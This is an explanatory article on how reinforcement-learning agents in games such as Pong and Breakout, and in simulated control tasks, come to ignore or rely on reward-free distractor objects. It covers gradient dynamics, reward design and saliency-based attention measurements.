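# Distractor objects in reinforcement learning: when trained agents ignore objects that carry no reward, and how reward design changes this

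## What counts as a distractor object, and what it means to ignore one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for certain outcomes, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. A distractor object is one that brings no reward and that the best way of playing does not need. Training does not always teach an agent to ignore such objects completely. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained on the video game Pong with a second ball that never brought reward still attended to that ball at the end of training and sometimes played it. How surprising this is depends on what "distractor" and "ignore" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses. An agent can, for example,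 ignore an object in one sense while relying on it in another.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Pong is a simple table-tennis game in which two paddles, one at each side of the screen, move up and down to return a ball. The agent controls one paddle and a fixed program controls the other. At every step the agent receives an observation. For Beylier and colleagues' agents, this was a stack of the last four screen images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is travelling. Each image was converted to grey and measured 84 by 84 pixels. The agent then chooses an action, which in Pong means moving up, moving down or staying put. The environment returns a reward of +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and here it is usually a neural network.

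Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common setting, a point won sixty steps from now adds about 0.55 to the return. The value of a state (a full description of the situation) is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards, so an optimal policy always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$.

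Most experiments on distractors in games use one of a few learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate $Q^*$ for every action, takes the action with the highest estimate, and trains repeatedly on stored past moves. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a network with two outputs, an "actor" that gives the policy and a "critic" that estimates the value. It makes an action more likely when the result is better than the critic's estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is also an actor-critic method, but it limits how far a single update can shift the policy.

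### When part of the state is irrelevant

Split the state $s$ into a part $x$ that the agent needs and a part $d$ that may be a distractor. The natural test is whether the best action depends on $x$ alone. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, made this precise under the name "policy irrelevance". For a given $x$, the part $d$ is irrelevant if some single action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever value $d$ takes:

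$$\exists a\ \ \forall d\ \ \forall a' :\quad Q^*((x,d),a) \ \ge\ Q^*((x,d),a')$$

If this holds for every $x$, then $d$ is irrelevant in the whole game.

An item is often irrelevant only in some states, so it can be a distractor at one moment and essential the next. In Jong and Stone's main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The destination doesn't affect which way the taxi should go until the passenger is aboard. After that it does, except in four squares at the bottom of the grid, where the walls make north an optimal move for every destination.

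If a variable that matters is duplicated, each copy counts as irrelevant under the definition because the other carries the same information, but the agent still needs at least one of them. This matters a great deal in Pong. Jong and Stone also show that a variable can be unnecessary for playing well and still be useful for learning to play well. In a four-state toy problem, a learner that ignores the irrelevant variable merges two states with different returns. Both actions then seem to lead to the same place, so the learner settles on the one with the larger immediate reward. An agent halfway through training may therefore benefit from information that the finished policy doesn't need.

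*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin et al., 2023) sets a stricter condition. It defines a pixel as a distraction only if changing it leaves both the optimal policy and $Q^*$ unchanged, so that the derivative of each with respect to that pixel is zero. Because this definition considers one pixel at a time, it brings back the problem of duplicates. If one pixel of a paddle changes, the others still show where the paddle is, so a definition for objects has to cover all of an object's pixels at once.

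The difference between the two conditions is clearest for an object that gives reward regardless of what the agent does. Imagine a lamp on the Pong screen that switches on and off at random and gives the agent a small reward while it is lit. The lamp changes the value of the situation, so it fails Grooten and colleagues' condition, but no action affects it and the best move stays the same. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves the general result. When the reward is the sum of a part that actions can influence and a part that they cannot, the value splits into the same two parts, and any policy that is optimal for the controllable part is optimal for the whole. The lamp still does harm, because its rewards add variance to the return unless they happen to offset the other rewards, and the number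 of trials that suffices, on the paper's bound, to estimate a policy's value grows in proportion to that variance. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) proves a result for the converse case, in problems where the evolution of $x$ does not depend on $d$. If the reward also depends only on $x$, then so does the value of every policy that uses only $x$.

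### Reward-free objects that matter

A distractor object is both reward-free, meaning that contact with it doesn't change the reward, and irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't affect which action is best. The lamp is irrelevant but gives reward, so it isn't a distractor. Many other objects are reward-free but relevant. An agent gets no reward for picking up a key, but if the key opens a chest with a reward inside, the best policy depends on where the key is and whether the agent is holding it. A wall gives no reward either, but it affects which routes are open. The score display in Pong meets both conditions, since it changes whenever a point is won or lost but no sensible stroke depends on it.

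The opponent's paddle in Pong is harder to classify. The agent can't touch it and gets no reward from it. But the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball up and down with a small delay, and Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured a correlation above 99% between the paddle's height and the ball's. They found agents that positioned their own paddle by the opponent's and largely ignored the ball, possibly because the ball's image flickers and the paddle is a steadier signal. When they removed the opponent from the inputs and trained again, the agents still learned to play, so a good policy doesn't need it. I would count the opponent's paddle as reward-free and close to irrelevant in ordinary Pong, although an agent that has learned to rely on it can't play without it.

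Some researchers define distractors by control instead. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, treat part of the observation as a distractor if no intervention on the agent's actions would change how that part later behaves. This criterion is useful when nobody knows in advance what matters, and an experimenter can test it by randomising the actions. But whether an agent can control something doesn't settle whether it is relevant to the task. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) uses the example of a stock-keeping problem in which customer demand is unaffected by what the shopkeeper orders. Revenue still depends on demand, so a shopkeeper who ignored it would order badly. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) gives the example of a dancer's own shadow, which the dancer controls completely but has no reason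 to watch. Beylier and colleagues' unrewarded ball is similar, because it bounces off the agent's paddle and so a test for control would not class it as a distractor.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses "distractor" differently, for a square in a grid world that gives a small reward, 0.01, each time the agent takes a certain action there. This reward may draw the agent away from the real goal, and an agent that stays on the square is responding to the reward.

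### What makes a distractor hard to ignore

The most direct difficulty is that a distractor can look like a rewarded object. Beylier and colleagues used a white ball and a yellow ball, but their agents saw greyscale images, in which the usual conversion formula gives the two colours values of about 236 and 226 out of 255. An agent must therefore tell the balls apart mostly by how they move and what happens when it hits them. *AD3* (2024) addresses the extreme case, in which distractors, such as a shifted copy of the agent, are visually indistinguishable from what matters.

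Other distractors have no distinctive appearance but vary along with reward or progress through the game, as a score display or a clock does. Liu and colleagues explain why data from ordinary play may not expose such a distractor. Suppose a hidden cause $C$ drives both the agent's action and some dial $d$, so that each equals $C$ plus a little noise. The action can then be predicted well from the dial, possibly better than from the agent's own next position, although the action has no effect on the dial. Their benchmark mixes distractors of this sort with others that imitate the statistics of the agent's real joint readings. On a task where a simulated arm must reach a target, an agent that saw only the true readings averaged a return of 925, compared with 8 when the hardest set of distractors was mixed in. The effect varied a good deal by task. In a walking task at the medium distractor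 level, the agent that saw everything did no worse than the one that saw only the true readings.

An unpredictable distractor, such as flickering static, causes a different problem because it makes every observation look new even though it contains nothing to learn. Complicated but predictable distractors may be worse for an agent with a world model, a network that learns to predict what the agent will see next. *Policy-shaped prediction* reports experiments in which world models learned to reproduce complicated but perfectly predictable backgrounds in excellent detail. This happens because a world model is trained to predict every part of the picture, whether or not the policy uses it.

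Finally, a distractor may once have carried reward. If an agent has earned points by hitting a second ball and the ball then stops earning points, it immediately becomes a distractor by every definition above, but the network still has the weights that moved the paddle toward it. Beylier and colleagues note a parallel in research on human attention, where reward also shapes what people look at, but they do not assume a shared mechanism.

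### Four meanings of "ignore"

In the strictest sense, an agent ignores an object if its network does not encode it, meaning that nothing in the network's internal activity reveals where the object is. Researchers check this by training a second network to recover the information. *Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) uses recordings of 100,000 steps of play in front of 20 moving backgrounds that the agent had not seen before, and trains a small network to identify the background from the agent's internal representation. The more accurate its guesses, the more irrelevant information the representation holds. Failing this test can be harmless, because the agent's network may carry the position of a second ball through several layers but give it no weight when choosing an action.

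More often, "ignore" means that saliency on the object is close to zero. A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the network's output, and "attention" in this literature usually means such a score, not the attention layers inside a transformer. Low saliency does not establish that an object is irrelevant to the agent. When the score is a gradient, it describes the effect of a tiny change to the pixel, and a larger change could still affect the output. Saliency can also be low on an object that is central to the game. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time and showed almost no saliency on the approaching ball. Saliency moved to the ball only after a winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the outcome any more.

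One can also change the object and see whether the action changes. The agent ignores $d$ if $\pi(x,d) = \pi(x,d')$ for every alternative $d'$, where $\pi$ is the policy. This test comes closest to the formal definition, but uses the agent's actual policy instead of the optimal one. Its results can contradict a saliency map. Maps of Delfosse and colleagues' agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like sensible play, but the agents fell to the level of random play when the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle and left the ball in view. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, conclude that only altering the game can expose such a shortcut, since a map shows that an object influences the agent but not what the agent uses it for.

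The agent never saw a screen with a missing paddle in training, so it might play badly in this test just because the screen is unfamiliar. One variant reduces this problem by keeping the opponent visible but still while the ball approaches the agent. This breaks the link between the opponent's height and the ball's without changing how the objects look, and performance still drops. It also matters whether the experimenter records actions or only the final score, since an agent may respond to an object on every step without lowering its score.

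In the last, behavioural sense, an agent ignores an object if it does not go to it. This is the easiest meaning to observe and also the easiest to misinterpret. A robot that steers around a chair never touches it, but every turn it makes depends on the chair. A Pong paddle may return an unrewarded ball by accident because it was already in place to meet the rewarded one. To rule out such accidents, Beylier and colleagues set up trials in which the paddle could reach either ball but not both, so returning the unrewarded ball meant missing the rewarded one.

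## How learning from reward strengthens or weakens a distractor's influence

An agent comes to ignore a distractor only if training shrinks the weights through which that object affects its actions. The learning algorithm receives no labels identifying distractors, so this shrinking depends on the reward alone. In simple cases the reward is enough. But its corrective effect weakens as the agent improves, and if the distractor is correlated with the right move, training can strengthen the distractor's influence instead.

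### What the policy gradient does to a useless input

A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods. In the basic form of these methods, each action $a$ taken in state $s$ changes every weight $w$ in the policy by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(R-b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a\mid s)}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $R$ is the return that followed and $b$ is the return the agent expected. The derivative measures how strongly $w$ affected the probability of the chosen action. A weight that carries the distractor therefore gets its share of credit or blame even when the distractor had nothing to do with the result.

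Single updates are noisy for this reason, but they are correct on average. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves this for a single choice among several actions under a softmax policy, which turns each action's score into a probability. The average update to the score of action $i$ is proportional to $\pi(i)\,(r(i)-\bar r)$, where $r(i)$ is the action's reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the current policy. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, $r(i)-\bar r$ is close to zero for that action and $\pi(i)$ is close to zero for all the others, so the scores barely change.

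The following illustration applies this to a distractor. An agent has two actions, one of which is right, and two inputs. The first input always shows which action is right and has weight $w_x$. The second is a distractor with weight $w_d$. On each trial it favours the right action ($d=+1$) or the wrong one ($d=-1$), at random and equally often. The agent picks the right action with probability $\sigma(w_x+w_d d)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and earns a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to $w_d$ is

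$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma'(w_x+w_d)-\sigma'(w_x-w_d)\big],\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$$

The function $\sigma'$ peaks at zero and decreases on both sides. When both weights are positive, the second term is larger and the gradient is negative, so training reduces $w_d$. A distractor that favours the correct action helps little, because the agent would probably have chosen that action anyway, so the agent gains less in this case than it loses when the distractor favours the wrong action.

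The table gives the gradient at $w_d=0.5$ for three values of $w_x$. The last column gives the number of steps needed to halve $w_d$ at a learning rate of 1 if both weights follow the average gradient.

| $w_x$ | Right actions | Gradient on $w_d$ | Steps to halve $w_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | −0.043 | about 8 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.0088 | about 58 |
| 8 | 99.96% | −0.00017 | about 3,000 |

Training continues to shrink the distractor's weight once the policy is good, but very slowly. This slowdown alone doesn't leave the agent with a large distractor weight. If the useful input's weight starts at $w_x=1$ and the distractor's at $w_d=0.5$, and the two train together, $w_d$ falls to about 0.05 by the time $w_x$ reaches 4. A larger remaining weight needs another cause, such as the agent picking up the distractor late, when it already played well, or the useful input's weight growing much faster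 than the distractor's shrank.

A small weight left on the distractor barely reduces accuracy during training. With a weight of $w_x=8$ on the useful input and $w_d=0.5$ on the distractor, the agent is right on 99.98% of trials when the distractor favours the right action and on 99.94% when it doesn't. The distractor's weight has a noticeable effect only if the useful input is missing, in which case the agent follows the distractor 62% of the time.

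The same fading occurs beyond this example. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient for any single input is at most a multiple of the reward's standard deviation raised to the power 2/3. An agent that always responds to a situation in the same way gets nearly the same reward each time, so the standard deviation, and with it the gradient, is close to zero even if the response is poor. The result also applies to PPO. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't solve the problem, because they rescale a whole batch at once, and situations in which reward hardly varies still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. In a game, then, nearly all of the gradient on a distractor's weight comes from positions in which the outcome is still uncertain.

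The gradient also has a minimum size. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that this minimum is proportional both to the gap between the current value and the best possible value and to the smallest probability that the policy gives the best action in any state. Training therefore continues as long as the agent earns less than the best possible reward and sometimes takes the best action. This result doesn't guarantee that training will change a distractor weight that doesn't reduce reward.

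### When the distractor goes with the right action

Now let the distractor favour the right action on a fraction $q$ of the trials instead of exactly half. The gradient becomes

$$q\,\sigma'(w_x+w_d)-(1-q)\,\sigma'(w_x-w_d)$$

If $w_d$ starts at zero, any $q$ above one half makes it grow. At $w_x=1$ and $w_d=0.5$, the gradient changes from negative to positive when $q$ passes about 0.61. At $q=0.7$ it is +0.034, nearly as large in magnitude as the earlier negative gradient.

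Chance alone can produce such a value in a small sample. In about one out of six batches of ten independent trials, the distractor favours the right action at least seven times. These accidents cancel out over a long run, but more slowly in a video game, because successive frames are far from independent. A second ball that happens to be near the first stays near it for many frames.

A real correlation doesn't cancel out. If $q$ stays at 0.7, $w_d$ tends towards $\tfrac12\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.42, however long training lasts. This happens even though the first input alone always identifies the right action. The distractor still speeds up learning a little on the trials where it helps, and those outnumber the trials where it doesn't.

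The order in which an agent learns to use its inputs also matters. With $q=0.7$ and $w_d=0$, the gradient on the distractor is 0.079 at $w_x=1$ but only 0.00013 at $w_x=8$, so an agent that already plays well barely picks up a new correlation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift of the points made it possible to separate them by horizontal position alone, the network ignored vertical position, because the examples it already classified correctly contributed almost no gradient. Learning a useful feature first can therefore keep an agent from picking up a distractor, but the reverse can also happen. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, report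 that features a maze agent already valued similarly slowed its learning of new ones.

An agent that has learned to use a correlation does badly when that correlation no longer holds. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ordinary PPO with a version whose policy and critic see only the relevant features. Ordinary PPO failed when features that had been informative by coincidence in training became noise at test time, and the restricted version closed at least 99.8% of the gap. The restricted version had to be given the list of relevant features, so the comparison shows why ordinary PPO failed but not how an agent could identify those features itself.

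The type of model used for the policy also matters. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested agents on a grid where they had to pick up whichever of three coloured balls the instructions named, with a red box present as a distractor. Policies built from decision trees reached the right ball wherever the box was. Neural-network policies did worse, and an analysis of each input's contribution found that they relied heavily on the squares around the target and that the instruction made them less likely to pick it up. Both kinds of policy learned from reward, so reward alone did not determine which cues they used.

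### Many distractors and a limited training budget

Small weights on distractors may cause harm when there are many of them, even though a single one is harmless. If a hundred independent distractors each have a weight of 0.05, their combined effect on a typical trial is as large as that of one distractor with a weight of 0.5. *MDP Playground* (2019) found that, as expected, performance in a toy control problem fell as irrelevant dimensions were added to two relevant ones.

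Liu and colleagues measured this on a larger scale with six simulated control tasks, in which the agent receives a list of numerical readings, such as joint angles, rather than an image. They added 6, 50 or 100 irrelevant readings, left the tasks otherwise unchanged, and trained agents for 300,000 steps with SAC (soft actor-critic, a method that reuses stored moves and encourages varied actions).

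They also used their test for control to remove distractors before training, a method they call Interventional Boundary Discovery. It records 80 stretches of play under a fixed, fairly regular pattern of movement and 80 under completely random actions, each 200 steps long. For each reading, it measures how much the value typically changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, then compares the two sets of recordings with a statistical test. It keeps the readings that change differently under random actions and masks the rest.

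The table shows average returns over five runs for the two larger distractor sets.

| Task | True readings | Added readings | Return with all readings | Return with the mask | Return with true readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 24 | 50 | 902 | 792 | 785 |
| Walker, walk | 24 | 100 | 414 | 842 | 785 |
| Cheetah, run | 17 | 50 | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| Cheetah, run | 17 | 100 | 63 | 436 | 472 |
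| Reacher, hard | 6 | 50 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| Reacher, hard | 6 | 100 | 8 | 907 | 925 |
| Cartpole, swing-up | 5 | 50 | 725 | 834 | 821 |
| Finger, spin | 9 | 50 | 365 | 587 | 775 |
| Hopper, hop | 15 | 50 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With only six distractors, the walker and the cheetah did as well as with none, and the reacher still scored 748. In most settings where distractors had lowered returns, the mask restored them to about the level reached with the true readings alone. The main exception was the finger task. The hopper learned almost nothing even with clean inputs, so distractors don't explain its poor result. The mask also helped when Liu and colleagues switched to TD3, another actor-critic method, raising the return on the walker with 100 distractors from 142 to 734.

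Liu and colleagues argue that the ratio of distractors to true readings predicts the loss of return better than the number of distractors does. Across the walker, cheetah and reacher tasks, once distractors outnumbered true readings, doubling the ratio cut the return (relative to an agent with clean inputs) to roughly a third. This relationship is only approximate, and it doesn't hold in the cartpole task, where the agent lost only about an eighth of its return with ten distractors for every true reading.

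Selecting readings by their statistical association with the agent's actions usually gave worse results than keeping every reading, even though the experimenters told these methods how many readings to keep. One of the better methods scored 28 on the reacher task with 50 distractors, where two of the six readings it kept were distractors. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to those two distractors. But the task has six true readings, so the method must also have dropped two of them, and that loss could explain the score just as well.

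Liu and colleagues think the agents failed to ignore the extra readings because of limits in the training, not in the task. They think sufficiently large policies could learn to ignore the distractors, but that a finite amount of training gives too much weight to readings that happen to vary with the true state or with progress through an episode. This agrees with the worked example, in which correlated inputs gain weight early and lose it slowly. But their main experiments used one network size and one training length, so they don't show how much larger or longer-trained an agent would have to be to ignore the distractors.

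### How the learning algorithm changes what an agent relies on

DQN learns to estimate returns and doesn't use the policy gradient, so any object that helps predict the return is useful to it, even one that doesn't affect which action is best. Two agents could therefore earn similar scores in the same game while relying on different objects.

Beylier and colleagues found such a difference in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts the whole spread of possible returns, not just the average. All four used the same network up to the final layer. The researchers then tracked each object's share of the total saliency on labelled objects.

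Early in training, attention shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle in all four algorithms, before scores improved much. Later, attention returned to the bricks in DQN and QR-DQN, ending at about 60%, while it stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO. DQN scored only about 200, but QR-DQN scored about 400, as A2C and PPO did, so poor play doesn't explain the difference in attention.

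When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO lost almost none. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which covered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. So DQN and QR-DQN lost score because the change affected something they relied on, not simply because the picture was different.

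DQN and QR-DQN had come to depend on the bricks' exact shade, which they didn't need. Because the player scores by hitting bricks, this experiment shows excess reliance on a rewarded object's appearance, not attention to a distractor.

Beylier and colleagues suspected that this comes from the replay buffer, where DQN and QR-DQN store their past moves. In their view, replaying rare but informative moments ties the network to the particular brick patterns on screen at the time. DQN's focus on predicting returns does not readily explain the result, even though the remaining bricks are a good guide to the points still to come. A2C and PPO also train a critic to predict returns, and in these agents the critic shares every layer with the actor up to the one where Beylier and colleagues measured attention.

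To test this, they trained agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 moves. DQN's attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and the agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks while achieving similar scores. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer can't be the whole explanation there. Each setting had only three agents. Buffer size affects how often rare moments are replayed, but a small buffer also holds only recent moves, so the agent trains on situations close to those its current policy produces, as A2C does. The experiment shows that buffer size matters but doesn't separate these two reasons.

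### Brightness, contrast and size

How an object looks can affect its influence before the agent has learned anything about it from reward. If the distractor in the worked example took the values +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, each unit of weight would have twice the effect on the action, and the weight would change twice as fast. Starting from the same effect on the action, the distractor would therefore gain or lose influence four times as quickly. Similarly, a bright object on a black background gives the network larger inputs than its surroundings do. Black pixels enter the network as zeros, and the weights attached to a zero input receive no update.

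In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 PPO agents to control a simulated human arm. The agents saw small greyscale images and had to either hold a fingertip on a target or follow a moving one. Some versions of the task included a still or moving distractor of the same shape as the target. The researchers varied the brightness of the target, distractor and background separately.

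With a still distractor, agents did worse the closer its brightness was to the target's, and they needed more contrast to follow a moving target than to point. With a moving distractor, brightness hardly mattered. This is partly because of what the agents could see. In the still conditions they received a single frame, and since the two objects had the same shape, only brightness distinguished them. If the objects are equally bright too, the input doesn't show which one is the target, so reaching for the wrong one isn't a failure to learn from reward. In the moving conditions the agents saw a tenth of a second of movement, which gave them a second cue.

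Brightness also affected how well agents kept a skill when the scene looked different. They generally did better when the order of brightness stayed the same as in training (for instance, with the target still darker than the distractor) than when it was reversed. Agents trained with a black target on a black background performed best in training but were the least robust, and in the pointing task they failed after even minor changes in brightness. (The rendered images presumably kept some shading, since a truly black target would be invisible on a black background.) Selder and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to treat every pixel above zero as part of an object, a rule that works on a black background but fails on a grey one.

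The study measured performance, not attention, so it can't show whether a brighter distractor draws more attention from an agent that can tell it from the target. The evidence on size is more direct. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, but not the paddles, in their own version of Pong, the untrained network already gave the ball much more attention than it gave a normal-sized one. Training then reduced attention to the paddles, although it had slightly increased it in the normal game, and the agents learned in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million. The extra attention to the ball before training comes from the picture and the method of measurement, since the network had not yet learned anything. The different results of training suggest that the agents also found a different way to play, but this rests on three agents per setting, and Beylier and colleagues warn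 that they could not fully separate the two effects.

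## Measuring how much attention an agent gives to an object

Beylier and colleagues' test with the doubled ball showed that an attention score depends partly on the picture and the method of measurement. Judging a distractor's score therefore requires knowing how researchers calculate it. They first compute a saliency map and then reduce it to one number per object.

### Three ways to compute a saliency map

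Gradient methods take the derivative of an output $y$ with respect to each pixel $x_p$, usually ignoring its sign:

$$S_p = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient map, but the map is often noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) left gradient maps out of their study of Atari agents, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, because such maps can highlight regions irrelevant to the game.

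Perturbation methods change part of the image and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small region around a location $(i,j)$ and compared the network's action scores $\pi_u$ (its outputs before they become probabilities) for the original image $I$ and the blurred image $I'_{ij}$:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

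The experimenters chose a blur because covering the region with a grey square would add new edges and a new colour. A blurred ball is still on the screen, but its position is less certain. The method is slow, since the network has to process a new image for every location. Even when they tested only every fifth pixel in each direction, an 80 by 80 image took 256 runs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's portion among the neurons below that, and continues down to the pixels. Neuron $i$ receives

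$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the layer above and $q_{ij}$ measures how much $i$ contributed to $j$. The fractions for each $j$ add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Versions of LRP define $q_{ij}$ differently. For video games, Beylier and colleagues counted only positive contributions. They set $q_{ij}$ to the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight connecting it to $j$, or to zero if that product is negative. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has three inputs that contribute 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3. The first two receive relevance of 0.75 and 0.25. The third receives none, although it lowers the neuron's activation from 0.8 to 0.5. An object that affects the agent mainly by suppressing neurons can therefore score close to zero.

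In the final step, from the first layer of neurons to the pixels, they divided relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of pixel brightness. Any pixel that a first-layer neuron covers can therefore receive relevance, including empty background next to a ball.

LRP is closely related to the gradient, although the method doesn't use gradients (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, 2016). *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proves that LRP's basic rule, which keeps negative contributions, gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value. The proof covers networks whose only nonlinear steps are max-pooling and rectified units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Beylier and colleagues' networks also use rectified units, so their maps differ from gradient maps largely because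 the maps leave out negative contributions.

### Building the attention profile

A saliency map has thousands of values for every frame. Beylier and colleagues reduce these to one number per object, which they call the h-profile, as follows:

1. They collect 50 inputs, each a stack of four frames, and label which pixels belong to each object. In every input all the objects are present and none overlap.
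2. For each input, they use LRP to divide the network's output among the 512 neurons of its last hidden layer. They keep the smallest set of neurons that together carry at least 90% of the relevance.
3. They take each of these neurons in turn, set its relevance to 1 and that of all the others to 0, and propagate this down to the pixels. The result is a map of where that neuron "looks".
4. They add up the map's values over the pixels of each object.
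5. They multiply each sum by the neuron's own relevance to the output, add the results for all the selected neurons, and average over the 50 inputs.

As a formula, the attention to object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ \sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $S$ the selected neurons, $R_k(x)$ the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, $P_o$ the pixels of the object, and $R_p^{(k)}(x)$ the relevance of pixel $p$ to neuron $k$.

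Take a single input and suppose that only two neurons pass the 90% cut.

| Neuron | Relevance to the output | Relevance on ball 1 | Relevance on ball 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Ball 1 scores $0.6\times0.5 + 0.4\times0.2 = 0.38$ and ball 2 scores $0.6\times0.1 + 0.4\times0.3 = 0.18$. The remaining 0.44 falls on the paddles, the score displays and the background. Neuron B responds more to ball 2 than to ball 1, but the profile doesn't show this because neuron A has more influence on the output.

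An earlier version of the profile, in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), averaged relevance over an object's pixels, leaving out pixels with zero relevance. The later version sums relevance instead, so large objects can score higher. For example, if a paddle has 16 pixels with a relevance of 0.01 each and a ball has 4 pixels with 0.03 each, the ball has the higher average (0.03 against 0.01), but the paddle has the higher sum (0.16 against 0.12).

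Summing relevance over an object's pixels makes sense for measuring how much of the agent's decision depends on the whole object, but it favours objects that cover many pixels. Averaging skips pixels with zero relevance, so a ball with a single relevant pixel can score as high as one that is relevant all over. The choice should matter little when comparing two balls of equal size, and the 2024 version also reports that agents still attended to the unrewarded ball. But comparisons between a ball and a paddle, or a ball and a wall of bricks, depend on whether relevance is summed or averaged.

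The 2024 version also measured which objects each neuron responds to together. It counted an object as part of a neuron's combination only if the object's average relevance was more than a quarter of that of the neuron's most relevant object. Most neurons responded either to balls alone or to balls together with one of the paddles. The attention profile doesn't show these combinations, because a neuron that tracks the distance between ball and paddle adds to both objects' scores in the same way as two neurons that each track one object.

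The number of inputs seems to matter less. When Beylier and colleagues varied it from 5 to 200, the scores changed but the overall pattern stayed similar, even with few inputs. In Breakout, they compared a fixed set of inputs with new ones collected at each measurement. Both gave the same final profiles, but for DQN and QR-DQN the size of the shifts between ball and bricks differed at some points during training. The profile also can't describe what an agent attends to when two balls cross, because all objects must be separate in every input.

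### The hint-pixel check

One way to test a saliency method is to train an agent to rely on a known cue. To test their blur method in 2017, Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame that showed the action a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices, by imitation and not from reward. A control group trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so these agents had to look at the game itself.

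After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the experimenters couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. Saliency was high on the hint pixels for agents with informative hints (the paper's "overfit" agents) and on the game objects for control agents.

The saliency maps also helped people with no training in the field. Thirty-one students watched videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, and 36% said the control agent had the more robust strategy. With the maps added to the videos, this rose to 58%, though about a quarter still chose the overfit agent.

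Since the random hint pixels were distractors, the check shows that the blur method can distinguish a cue that an agent relies on from a similar-looking one that it has no reason to use. But this was an easy case because the informative hints revealed the answer on every frame. The check doesn't help much with interpreting a small score for a ball that sometimes crosses the screen near the rewarded one.

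### Claims that nobody had tested

In most studies, nobody knows beforehand what the agent attends to, and researchers have often looked at a saliency map and offered a plausible explanation of it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps. All 46 interpreted salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three were supported by any further evidence.

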